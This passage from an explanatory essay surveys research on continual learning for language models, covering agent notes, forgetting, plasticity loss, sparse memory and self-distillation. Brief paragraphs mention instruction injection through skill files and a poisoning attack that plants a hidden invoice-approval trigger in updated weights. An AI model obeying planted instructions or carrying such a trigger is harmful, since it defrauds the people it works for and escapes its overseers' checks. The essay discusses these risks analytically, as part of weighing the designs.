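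The results on changing facts are harder to interpret. Harrington and colleagues used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, which an ordinary product would look up in the current article. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct wording. GEPA did best on the changed facts, reaching 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation lowered the score on unchanged facts even more. In an appendix that removes trivial edits and gives partial credit, the retrained models no longer did worse on unchanged facts, but most methods hardly learned the new facts either.

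Written advice helped with short sequences of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step sequences from 32.4% to 46.5%. Retraining a smaller model on a stronger agent's successful runs raised its success rate from zero to 40%. Neither method helped much on ten-step sequences.

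Harrington and colleagues conclude that text-based methods alone are not enough in most of the situations they studied, although they accept that larger models, or models that reason before answering, might behave differently. A stronger model would presumably write better notes and use them better. The share-price test supports their conclusion best, because organizing the notes better would not have solved the problem. The case for retraining is weaker for facts and procedures, which notes and retrieval can supply.

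### The case for leaving the weights alone

Nathan Lambert thinks that continued scaling will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it", as Transformer quotes him. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a similar argument by analogy with aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. An employer has little reason to care where the learning is stored if the work gets done equally well. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, redefines continual learning to include abilities that accumulate in the software around the model as well as in its parameters.

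Learning without changing the weights has considerable practical advantages. Aubakirova and Bornstein (2026) argue for updating weights in their investors' essay, *Why We Need Continual Learning*, but they concede that prompting once looked like a hack and kept improving automatically as models improved. A company can give its library of notes to next year's model. Chalef and colleagues point out that fine-tuning is tied to one model and is hard to inspect or undo. By contrast, an engineer who finds a bad instruction in a skill file can delete it.

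An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. Anyone who can add text to its notes can change what it does later, and Chalef and colleagues cite a study in which malicious instructions in skill files succeeded against leading models in up to 80% of attempts. A company that relies on notes therefore has to control who can write them, much as it would have to control the training data if it updated the weights.

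### Skills that are hard to write down

The most common objection, which also applied to the recruit with the notebook, is that notes hold facts better than skill. Aubakirova and Bornstein give the example of the visual texture that separates a tumour from a harmless artefact in a medical scan. Language can only approximate that texture, so they conclude that no prompt, however long, can convey it.

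That conclusion is too strong, because a context window can hold more than words. Many models turn images and sound into tokens, so a hospital could supply hundreds of labelled scans for a model to compare using attention. Epoch AI also suggests storing tacit knowledge in a learned set of keys and values that need not correspond to any text. One of the compression methods that Harrington and colleagues tested works this way. It was stable but mostly failed to learn new tasks, so for now this reply relies more on possibility than on demonstrated results.

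Aubakirova and Bornstein also object, more fundamentally, that a filing cabinet containing every fact has learned nothing, because it never had to compress the facts and so find the patterns that connect them. But an agent that reduces 500,000 tokens to 1,000 has to compress too, though it may do so badly. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to compress well by rewarding them for writing and understanding useful memories and penalizing length. Its author has not yet tried the experiment.

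Even so, the essay distinguishes between having the right information and being more intelligent, and predicts that real gains in intelligence will come only from the next generation of models. If the essay is right, an agent's notes would grow from month to month, but its judgement wouldn't improve until the developer's next training run.

### Not knowing what to look for

An agent's notes only help if it has a reason to search them. Suppose that in March a firm discovers that a supplier's "new bank details" came from a fraudster, and the agent files a note under the supplier's name. In October a different supplier sends new bank details. The agent treats this as a routine update, so it doesn't look for notes about fraud. A bookkeeper who had dealt with the March fraud would probably be suspicious at once, without deciding to remember anything.

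The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Li and colleagues found that agents usually opened the relevant skill files, and that the remaining failures often came after the files were opened. But each task came with a small set of files that experts had chosen for it. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites research on larger libraries in which agents failed by selecting the wrong skill. Chalef and colleagues cite a survey which found that search through a flat list of skills gets worse as the list grows.

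One reply is that short notes don't need searching. The notes come to 40,000 tokens a year, so the agent can load all of them every morning. The March note is then already in the context window when the October message arrives, and attention can connect the two. This works only if the note mentions the bank details and not just the supplier's name, so the agent had to judge in March what would matter in October.

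Keeping the full record avoids that guess, but at 20 million tokens it is practical only with something like sparse attention, which has to select which entries to compare. The model therefore still has to find the relevant entries. This is probably less of a problem than it is for an agent with a search tool, because training can improve the selection and the model can select again for every token it writes, whereas the agent must first decide to search.

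## Learning by changing the weights after deployment

Notes on the March fraud help an agent only if it looks them up. If training on the fraud had changed the agent's weights instead, the lesson would affect how it read every later email about bank details, without a search. But the agent uses the same weights for French, arithmetic and everything else it can do, so a change that improves one ability can damage another.

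### Forgetting in a model with two weights

Two weights are enough to show how this happens. Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

prediction = w1·x1 + w2·x2

Task A has one example, with input (1, 1) and target 2. The weights (1, 1) fit it exactly. Task B has input (1, 0) and target 0, but the same weights predict 1.

Training changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that the weight multiplies. The second input in task B is zero, so training on B alone never changes w2. If each step removes half the error, w1 falls from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.25 and so on, until the weights are practically (0, 1). The model now gets B right but predicts 1 on A, where the answer is 2. The tasks don't conflict, since the weights (0, 2) fit both, but training on B alone doesn't reach those weights because it leaves w2 at 1.

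With replay, the training program keeps the example from A and takes a step on it after every step on B. The first B step gives (0.5, 1), which predicts 1.5 on A, and the A step then raises both weights by 0.25, to (0.75, 1.25). After ten such rounds the weights are about (0.06, 1.94), because the B steps lower w1 each time but don't change w2, which keeps everything it gains from the A steps.

Another method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It works badly in this example. Both weights matter equally to A, so the penalty pulls both towards 1. If the penalty counts as much as the error on B, the model settles at (0.5, 1) and gets both tasks wrong. Solving both tasks requires raising w2, but the penalty only discourages changing it. Real networks have billions of weights and many more ways to fit old and new tasks together, but training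 on new data alone still doesn't push the weights towards one.

### Networks that become worse at learning

Loss of plasticity is a separate problem from forgetting old material. It occurs when a network that has trained for a long time gets worse at learning anything new. Researchers had studied it mostly in small networks, and often on images or artificial data. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for it in GPT-style models trained on ordinary text.

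The researchers trained eight networks, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting the table that represents the vocabulary), on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn. Each language got 5 billion tokens before the next one began, and after Russian the cycle started again with fresh text. At the end of each cycle, they copied each network, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and recorded how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was new to the network each time.

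At first, practice on other languages usually helped. The largest network's score on the Vietnamese test improved by more than 1.5%. But every network eventually reached a point after which more training made it slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest got there after the first cycle and the 83-million-parameter network after the seventh. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law to these turning points:

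T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

Here P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling a network's size therefore lets it train on about 1.8 times as many tokens before the decline. The formula predicts 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a billion parameters and about 9 trillion tokens for seven billion. These predictions fit earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, but saw no consistent effect in seven-billion-parameter models trained on that amount.

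Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone will delay the problem without preventing it. That follows from their curve, but the delay could be very long. For a trillion-parameter network, the formula puts the turning point, where further training stops helping, at about 540 trillion tokens, far more text than any developer is known to have used. That prediction is not reliable, because such a network would be 3,000 times larger than the largest one tested. Still, for a large model that its developer replaces every year or two, forgetting looks like the more urgent problem. Performance also takes longer to fall below its early level than to reach the turning point. The 27-million-parameter network took 320 billion tokens to become worse at Vietnamese than it had been after one cycle.

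The decline can happen without an abrupt change of subject. When the researchers mixed all eight languages together, as in normal pretraining, the three networks they tested also declined, though the 27-million-parameter one took 475 billion tokens to fall below its starting point. In some networks, many units had become nearly inactive, including more than 95% of those in one layer of the 53-million-parameter network. But after the fifth cycle, the 12-million-parameter network kept losing plasticity with no increase in inactive units. Other researchers have proposed resetting inactive units from time to time, or limiting how large the weights can grow. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mention both ideas but did not test them.

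### Replay, adapters and sparse memory

Developers already use replay, which means mixing old data into new training. It works, but it takes more compute as experience accumulates, because a model trained on ten years of work has to train on data from all ten again while it learns from the eleventh. Replay also requires access to the old data, and a company that fine-tunes another developer's model usually doesn't have the original training set.

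Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A layer that turns 4,096 numbers into another 4,096 has a matrix of 16.8 million weights. LoRA freezes this matrix and trains two smaller ones beside it. The first reduces the 4,096 numbers to, say, 16, and the second expands them back to 4,096. The layer adds the result to its normal output. The two small matrices have 131,072 weights between them, less than 1% of the original, and removing them restores the old model exactly. But while they are in place, they affect the layer's output for every input, including inputs unrelated to the new training, so the model can still lose old skills. They can also store only a limited amount of new knowledge.

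Sparse memory updates are meant to confine each lesson to a few weights that little else depends on. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of 1.3 billion parameters in which one layer looks things up in a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but both are trained weights rather than temporary numbers computed from the text. Each token retrieves only a tiny fraction of the slots.

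When a new fact arrives, the program counts how often each slot is used while the model reads it. It then compares these counts with the slots' use in 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text. A slot's score is its share of all the retrievals for the new fact, multiplied by

log [(1,000 + 1) / (n + 1)]

where n is the number of ordinary batches that used the slot. Take two slots that the new fact uses equally. If one appeared in 2 of the ordinary batches and the other in 990, the first scores nearly 580 times as high. The second probably does something general, such as handling grammar, and is best left alone. Training then changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

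Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, filling each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact. They compared sparse updates with LoRA and with retraining all the weights, and checked for forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. The model's score on those questions fell by 89% with full retraining, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates, which taught it the new facts at least as well. Some of the advantage came from a different optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, but the model still forgot less with sparse updates when all three methods used the same optimiser.

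This model had its memory table from the start of pretraining, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports adding memory layers to existing models without pretraining them again. Those models adapted quickly and forgot very little, while full fine-tuning taught the models little and made them much worse at school mathematics problems. Both sets of experiments mostly concern facts, which models can also get from notes and search. It remains to be shown whether a few hundred slots can hold a skill, such as sensing when an invoice looks wrong.

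### A teacher that has seen the answer

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model imitate an expert's solution token by token, including phrasing it would never have used, so many of the weight changes have nothing to do with the lesson. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model write its own answer first and then correct it.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities that another model, the teacher, assigns to each token. It normally requires a stronger teacher, as *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) points out. Shenfeld and colleagues use the same model for both roles and give the teacher an unfair advantage. Suppose the question is which software tool to call, and with what settings, to book a meeting room. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.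 The teacher sees the question and an expert's solution, and the program reads off the probability it would have given to each token of the student's answer. Where the student named the wrong tool, the teacher's probability is low. The program then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. If x is the question, c the expert's solution and y the student's answer, training reduces the average of

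log [π(y | x) / π(y | x, c)]

over the student's own answers, where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer. (A version with the two probabilities' roles exchanged worked better in practice.) Researchers call this on-policy learning because the model trains on what it actually does. The teacher's corrections also stay close to the model's normal behaviour. By a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, ordinary fine-tuning moved the model almost twice as far from its original behaviour as the teacher was.

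Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, could learn about natural disasters that happened after its training ended. They used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. After training on the raw articles, the model got only 9% of questions fully right. Fine-tuning on questions and answers about the articles raised this to 80%, and self-distillation raised it to 89%. The same model got 91% when it was given the right article along with the question. Self-distillation had a larger lead over fine-tuning on indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, where it scored 98% and fine-tuning scored 80%.

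In another experiment, the model learned chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after another. With self-distillation, it kept the earlier skills, but with ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training on the next began. This result agrees with Harrington and colleagues' three-subject test.

The method needs about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and takes four times as long. It also depends on how well the teacher uses the solution it is given. It did worse than fine-tuning with a three-billion-parameter model, but four points better at seven billion parameters and seven points better at fourteen billion. This trend supports the expectation that scale will help, though fourteen billion parameters is still small. Some forgetting remained, and Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to make larger changes, such as turning a model that answers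 at once into one that reasons first.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) extends the idea to cases without an expert by giving the teacher feedback, such as the error message from a failed program. On coding problems, this method learned more for a given amount of forgetting than Group Relative Policy Optimisation, the common form of reinforcement learning. But *iSDFT* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which on-policy self-distillation increased forgetting over successive stages of training. Training a model on its own answers therefore doesn't guarantee that it keeps its old abilities, and a sequence of three skills is a short test of whether it does.

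### Models that write their own training text

The 9% score shows how little a model can learn from training on an article the way it trains on pretraining data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) train a model to do something like what students do when they rewrite a lecture in their own words before an exam. Their system, SEAL, has two loops.

In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. The program uses LoRA to fine-tune a copy of the model on this list, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. In the outer loop, the model writes several lists for each passage, and the program trains it to write lists like the one that led to the best answers.

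Without further training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly, and training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Training on implications the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7%, and to 47.0% after two rounds of the outer loop. That was slightly better than training on implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1 (46.3%). When the model had to learn from 200 passages at once, SEAL reached 43.8%. On visual puzzles, a smaller model that chose its own training settings succeeded 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before the outer loop. However, this test used only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

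SEAL does not prevent forgetting. As the model took in one passage after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell. It is also slow, because judging a single list means fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds of 50 passages, with five lists per passage, require 500 such trials, or four to six hours if run one at a time. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for each passage, so it still relies on an external grader, although Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions.

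In SEAL and its follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model supplies only training data and settings to an update procedure that people designed. The follow-up explains that a model could in principle write any code to change itself, including the software around it, so the phrase "self-adapting" may suggest more freedom than the model has.

### Updating weights while reading

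All these methods separate learning from use. Test-time training, which Safe Superintelligence reportedly uses in some form, combines them. Each token in a document is the correct prediction for the text before it, so the model can train on the document while reading it. One reason to do this, given in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), is that models with long context windows often fail on long texts even though the relevant passage is in the window, because their computation does not carry the information forward reliably.

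In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) limit the model's attention to the most recent 8,000 tokens. The model can use older text only through what its weights have stored. After every 1,000 tokens, the program measures how well the model predicted them and adjusts the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. Feed-forward layers process each token separately between the attention steps. Each adjusted layer is paired with a frozen one to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

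Pretraining has to change too, because this model needs starting weights that predict well after they have adapted to the text, while a normal model's weights only need to predict well as they are. So during pretraining the program lets the model adapt to each document, measures its loss along the way, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce that loss. In a small demonstration, Tandon and colleagues removed attention, leaving a network that could see only one token at a time. Test-time updates hardly helped this network after ordinary pretraining, but after the special pretraining they let it predict almost as well as a network with full attention.

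Their largest model had three billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. On books of 128,000 tokens, it had a slightly lower loss than a model with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster. Most of the advantage in loss came early in the text, and the two models were nearly equal by the end. The updates did not help with exact recall. When the text contained a hidden pass-key, the model with full attention found it 99% of the time and the updated model 6%. The updated model's attention reached back only 8,000 tokens, about 6% of the text, so it apparently found the key only when the key was within that range. Tandon and colleagues compare this to a person who remembers the ideas of a lecture from years ago but not its first word. If the comparison holds, the weights could store the gist while notes keep the details.

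Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) propose a more ambitious version in *Nested Learning*. They observe that the parts of an ordinary language model learn at only two speeds. Attention adapts to every token but keeps nothing once the text is gone, while the feed-forward layers keep what they learned in training but don't change afterward. Their design, Hope, adds intermediate speeds by replacing each feed-forward layer with a chain of layers that update at different intervals. One might update every thousand tokens, the next every ten thousand and another every hundred thousand. Each layer accumulates corrections between updates, then applies them together. If new material overwrites something in a faster layer, a slower one may still have it, and training can restore it to the faster one.

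Behrouz and colleagues converted two Llama 3 models, the larger with eight billion parameters, by making their existing layers update at different speeds and training them on another 15 billion tokens. In three tests where new categories kept arriving, such as types of bank enquiry, the converted models beat both elastic weight consolidation and the same Llama models working from examples in context. In another test, models learned to translate two little-known languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. The version that relied only on context did far worse than when it had learned each language separately. Hope with three extra speeds recovered nearly all of that loss.

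Hope's other results are more modest. When the researchers trained 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch, Hope averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a conventional model. But in a separate comparison, removing the multi-speed layers lowered the score by less than one point, so most of the gain came from other changes. Like Tandon and colleagues' model, Hope is still worse than full attention at retrieving exact details from a text. Nobody has yet published results for either design at close to the size of a leading commercial model.

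### From context into weights

A model usually loses what it gains from test-time training once the text that prompted the training is gone, so Behrouz and colleagues count test-time training as a kind of in-context learning. They compare today's models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. They explain that the brain stabilises new memories soon after an experience and later replays and reorganises them during sleep, but Hope addresses only the first stage.

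Self-distillation could provide the second, which researchers call consolidation. During the day, an agent works with frozen weights and collects notes and records in context. At night, a training program gives those records to the teacher but not the student, gives both models relevant tasks, and trains the student until it behaves as though it had the records in context. The agent then starts the next day with new weights and an emptier context window. The Wikipedia experiment followed almost the same procedure, with articles in place of a day's records.

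Consolidation could help with the fraud that nobody thinks to look up. In the Wikipedia experiment, retrieval scored 100% on the indirect questions, but only because the researchers always gave the model the right article. The distilled model scored 98% without anyone choosing an article for it. When asked about humanitarian aid, it used what it had learned about particular earthquakes.

A year of work comes to 20 million tokens, a hundred times as much text as those articles, and most of it isn't worth learning. Training has to include a way to select what to keep and create tasks that draw on it. The student model also can't learn much that the teacher model misses in the records. If the teacher reads a year of a firm's correspondence and still can't tell how the owner likes things done, distilling its behaviour won't teach the student that either.

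### Whether regular retraining already counts

AI companies can already do something like this more slowly, by turning a released model's failures into practice problems for its successor. If the company and its models count as one learner, it is arguably a continual learner that learns by replay, with each release playing a role like that of a night's sleep.

Dupoux and colleagues argue that engineers do most of the learning. This is true for now, but companies could automate much of the choice of training data, and people don't choose everything they learn either. The delay between updates isn't decisive on its own, since people also take time to consolidate what they learn. If a company cut its retraining cycle from four months to one night, it would be hard to say when retraining had become continual learning.

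Regular retraining falls short of human-level learning for a different reason. It mostly teaches the model what many customers have in common. The developer will probably fix a mistake that thousands of users report, but the habits of one family firm will never reach the training set, and the firm might not want them to. In the model's second year there, its weights would hold no more knowledge of those habits than they did on the first day.

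Retraining between releases is part of the current approach, whichever of these algorithms a company uses. Applying replay, LoRA, self-distillation or SEAL continually to a deployed model would extend that approach, because each starts from an ordinary pretrained network. Adding sparse memory or Hope's multi-speed layers to an existing model would also be an extension. The full design by Tandon and colleagues changes more, replacing full attention and altering what pretraining optimises, as does the one by Behrouz and colleagues, which replaces attention with a module that modifies itself. Both still learn by predicting the next token of a large body of text. None of these methods provides the new learning principle that some advocates of the replacement view want, and if one of them solved continual learning, that would support the extension view more than the replacement view.

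### Why a working method might stay in the laboratory

If each customer's experience changed the weights, each customer would need a separate set. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a million personal copies would take up 16 petabytes. Companies also save money by running many customers' requests through one copy of the weights at once, which they can't do if each customer has a different copy. Adapters make personal weights much cheaper because customers still share the large matrices. At the ratio in the earlier example, a personal adapter would take up about 125 megabytes, and a million of them would take up 125 terabytes.

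Personal adapters also keep one customer's information away from another, but they give up the pooled learning that Patel describes. Pooling puts experience into weights that everyone uses, so a model that has learned from a law firm's files might reveal something about them to a rival. It would also be hard for the firm to withdraw its data later, because the AI company can't find and remove one client's contribution to billions of weights the way it can delete a note. The AI company would have to retrain from a version that predates the data, or accept an approximate fix.

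Poisoned data is harder to detect in weights than in notes, because there is no bad instruction for an engineer to read. Shenfeld and colleagues found a harmless example of a model learning an unintended habit. Their teacher model, which was given a text, sometimes began its answers with "Based on the text", and the student model learned the phrase even though it had no text. The researchers suppressed it by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training, which they call a heuristic fix. An attacker would choose a habit that appears less often, such as approving any invoice that contains a certain phrase.

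Safety testing may be the hardest of these problems. A company could test its model after each update and restore the previous version if the results were worse, but it would have to know what to test for. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting as the average score on six benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction-following and coding. None of these benchmarks tests whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, and an average can stay the same even when one ability gets much worse.

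The timing of updates also affects how thoroughly a company can test its models. Nightly consolidation produces a fixed model that the company can examine before morning. Test-time training changes the weights in the middle of a conversation, so testers can examine the starting weights and the update rule but not every model that a user's text might produce. Personal adapters are also hard to test, even if they change only at night, because a company with a million of them could test only a sample and might miss a dangerous one.

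## The argument that the current approach is enough

People who expect today's methods to reach human-level learning don't usually claim that frozen weights are harmless. They claim that more and better training will make up for them, or that the companies will find whatever is missing along the way. Their argument has four premises:

1. As companies scale up pretraining, prediction loss keeps falling and broad abilities follow.
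2. The ability to learn is itself trainable, through in-context learning and reinforcement learning on long and varied tasks.
3. Gaps that looked fundamental have closed before, so the remaining ones probably will too.
4. If an idea is still missing, AI-assisted research inside the companies will find it.

Dario Amodei has defended versions of premises 1 to 3, and Jakub Pachocki has defended versions of 1 and 4. Only premises 1 and 2 support the sufficiency view. Premises 3 and 4 allow for a missing idea, so they support at most the extension view. Premise 4 could even be consistent with the replacement view, if the missing idea is a different way of learning.

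### What falling loss predicts

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives the loss of several models on the company's own code. To make these losses easier to picture, we can convert them to probabilities: e^(−loss) is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the actual next token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
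|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | 45% or more | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Results he calls groundbreaking |

A gain of ten percentage points thus separates a fluent chatbot from a system that does original mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be. He also says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He found this pattern afterwards, in a handful of models that also differed in what OpenAI did to them after pretraining. The pattern is a good reason to expect new abilities from a model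 with a lower loss, but not to expect any particular one, such as the ability to learn a job.

The loss fell steeply in 2026, and Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. So the figures also don't show what scale alone would have done.

The premise is harder to test because the floor is unknown. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as it approaches the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. This is reasonable: if the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. But if the curve flattened next year, researchers could disagree about whether the models were close to predicting everything predictable or the method had stopped producing gains before that point, and the loss figures alone couldn't settle the question.

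Critics can also object that OpenAI chose the measure and that nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. Pachocki accepts that companies use different data, so their losses are hard to compare. He also warns that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. Newer models, in turn, may predict code better partly because they trained on more of it. Still, the post doesn't read like an advertisement, since Pachocki wants developers to agree on loss levels that they won't go below until they can monitor their models better, and he concedes that publishing the numbers helps OpenAI's competitors.

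A more basic objection is that a low loss doesn't show how many examples a model will need to learn something new. Amodei granted part of this in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He called the difference in sample efficiency between models and people a genuine puzzle, but guessed it probably doesn't matter, because a trained model adapts well to whatever is in its context window. His defence of premise 1 therefore depends on premise 2.

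### Whether training can teach a model to learn

Amodei told Patel that he still holds the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, which he wrote down in 2017. The hypothesis is that clever new methods matter little compared with seven ingredients: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable. Pretraining and reinforcement learning each have their own objective that can keep scaling.

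Amodei's evidence comes from the early GPT models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of literary text, and models of that kind generalised badly to other writing. It trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web, and that model generalised much better. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of houses with their sizes and prices. The model continued the pattern as if it were fitting a line to the data, though nobody had trained it to do that. He thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change. Companies started with competition mathematics, moved on to code and are now adding many other kinds of work.

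He also says that reinforcement learning scales as predictably as pretraining did, and cites published results in which scores on mathematics contests rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time. On such a curve, if ten times the training raises a score from 50 to 60, reaching 70 takes another tenfold increase. These scores measure how well a model performs on the contests, and give little evidence of how quickly it would learn a new subject.

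Patel doubts that the comparison with GPT-2 explains what companies are doing. Some firms build practice environments that teach models to use Slack or a particular software interface, and he asks why they would bother if models could learn such things on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he takes this effort as a sign that models still lack the core of learning. He adds that people need very little practice to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so an AI that learned as people do would have solved much of robotics without companies collecting data in a thousand homes.

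Amodei replies that the environments aren't meant to cover every skill, any more than pretraining covers every sentence. Their variety is supposed to teach the model to handle unfamiliar work. This answers the question about Slack but makes the premise harder to check, because companies may model their environments on the tests. Suppose a benchmark asks a model to fix bugs in real software projects. A developer can build thousands of similar exercises without copying a single test question, and the score will rise. The model may have become a better programmer or only better at exercises of that form. Sutskever suspects that researchers take inspiration from benchmarks in this way without meaning to cheat. As training covers more kinds of work, fewer remain that could be used to test whether a model has learned the general skill.

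Amodei says that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks a program can check to tasks it can't, but he gives no measurements. He is almost certain that the current approach will be enough, with a little doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. A convincing test would leave one whole occupation out of training, then measure both how good the model was at it initially and how fast it improved.

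The two men came closest to such a test when they discussed Patel's video editors, who spend months learning his taste and his audience's. Amodei expects a future model to get the same understanding by reading past edits and the public's reactions, and by asking the staff questions. Patel replied that, in his experience, models do what he calls a seven-out-of-ten job when he asks them to pick the best clips from a transcript, and he has no way to coach them to do better.

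Coding seems to favour Amodei. He says engineers rarely complain that a model doesn't know their codebase, although a new colleague might need six months to learn it. Patel thinks coding is a special case because a codebase is already a written record of the work. Amodei replied that if reading the code replaces six months on the job, then a context window can supply what people call learning on the job, in coding at least. He is right about coding, but how far the argument extends depends on how much of the knowledge other jobs require has been written down. For example, little of what Patel's editors know about his taste seems to be written down.

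Amodei describes in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived version of human learning on the job. He thinks that, together with broad training, it "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He guessed that in one to three years, a model that had worked with Patel for six months would be as good as a human editor who had done the same, and called this a hunch with about even odds.

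### Whether past gaps predict the next one

Amodei made his best-known statement about continual learning in a Big Technology Podcast interview, *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*, released on 30 July 2025 (Transformer dates it to August). The host, Alex Kantrowitz, had quoted Patel's complaint that users are stuck with whatever abilities a model has on release.

Amodei first said that the gap might not matter much, because ten million Nobel laureates who could never absorb another textbook would still make many discoveries in biology. He then said that nothing in principle prevents a context window of 100 million words, which he took to be roughly what a person hears in a lifetime, although estimates for children imply that people reach that total at about age 13. He also mentioned ways of updating the weights, with an inner loop that learns within one episode of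 work and an outer loop that learns across many. Finally, he made the argument from past gaps. Two years earlier, he said, reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle, and it "turned out just to be RL". He thought there might already be some evidence that continual learning "will fall to scale, plus a slightly different way of thinking about things".

The last phrase puts him nearer the extension view than people often assume. It also fits his example, since companies got good reasoning by adding a kind of training that they hadn't been using at scale. But reasoning is only one case, and a favourable one, because a program can check the answers to mathematics problems. There is no such check on a bookkeeper's first six months at a family firm. People also remember the obstacles that researchers overcame, but some remain. Researchers first observed catastrophic forgetting more than 35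 years ago, as Transformer notes, and it still affects large language models.

Bing Liu is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning. He told Transformer that he thinks a solution would require a system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and learn from the data without overwriting what it learned before. Most research tests only the last of these abilities, using data that people have already sorted into tasks.

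Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, a claim that is easier to check. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces the remark to the No Priors podcast. Amodei was more cautious in February, when he told Patel there was a good chance of a solution "in the next year or two".

By early December 2026, no leading company appears to have released a general-purpose model that keeps learning from its work by changing its weights. In July, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* still described continual learning as an open problem and observed that most of the field treats it as a matter of managing context. Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How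 to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but he thinks the cure lies in his own group's ideas and that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. In *AI #197*, his early December news survey, Zvi Mowshowitz names GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model and judges that it became more intelligent but worse at many forms of useful work.

Douglas could answer that "satisfying" never meant changing the weights. *When Memories Get Good* predicted that better use of notes and long contexts would make a prosaic kind of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027, without any theoretical breakthrough. In its example, Claude ignores a trivial note about an apple when it isn't relevant, while Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, always mentions it. Choosing when to use a note is a real improvement, and it may be enough for many customers. But if "satisfying"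 means human-level learning, nothing public suggests that Douglas's prediction has come true, with a few weeks of the year left. Outsiders can't know whether an unreleased model would change that.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Even if nobody at the companies has the missing idea, their models might help find it. By autumn 2026, several measurements suggested that AI was speeding up AI research.

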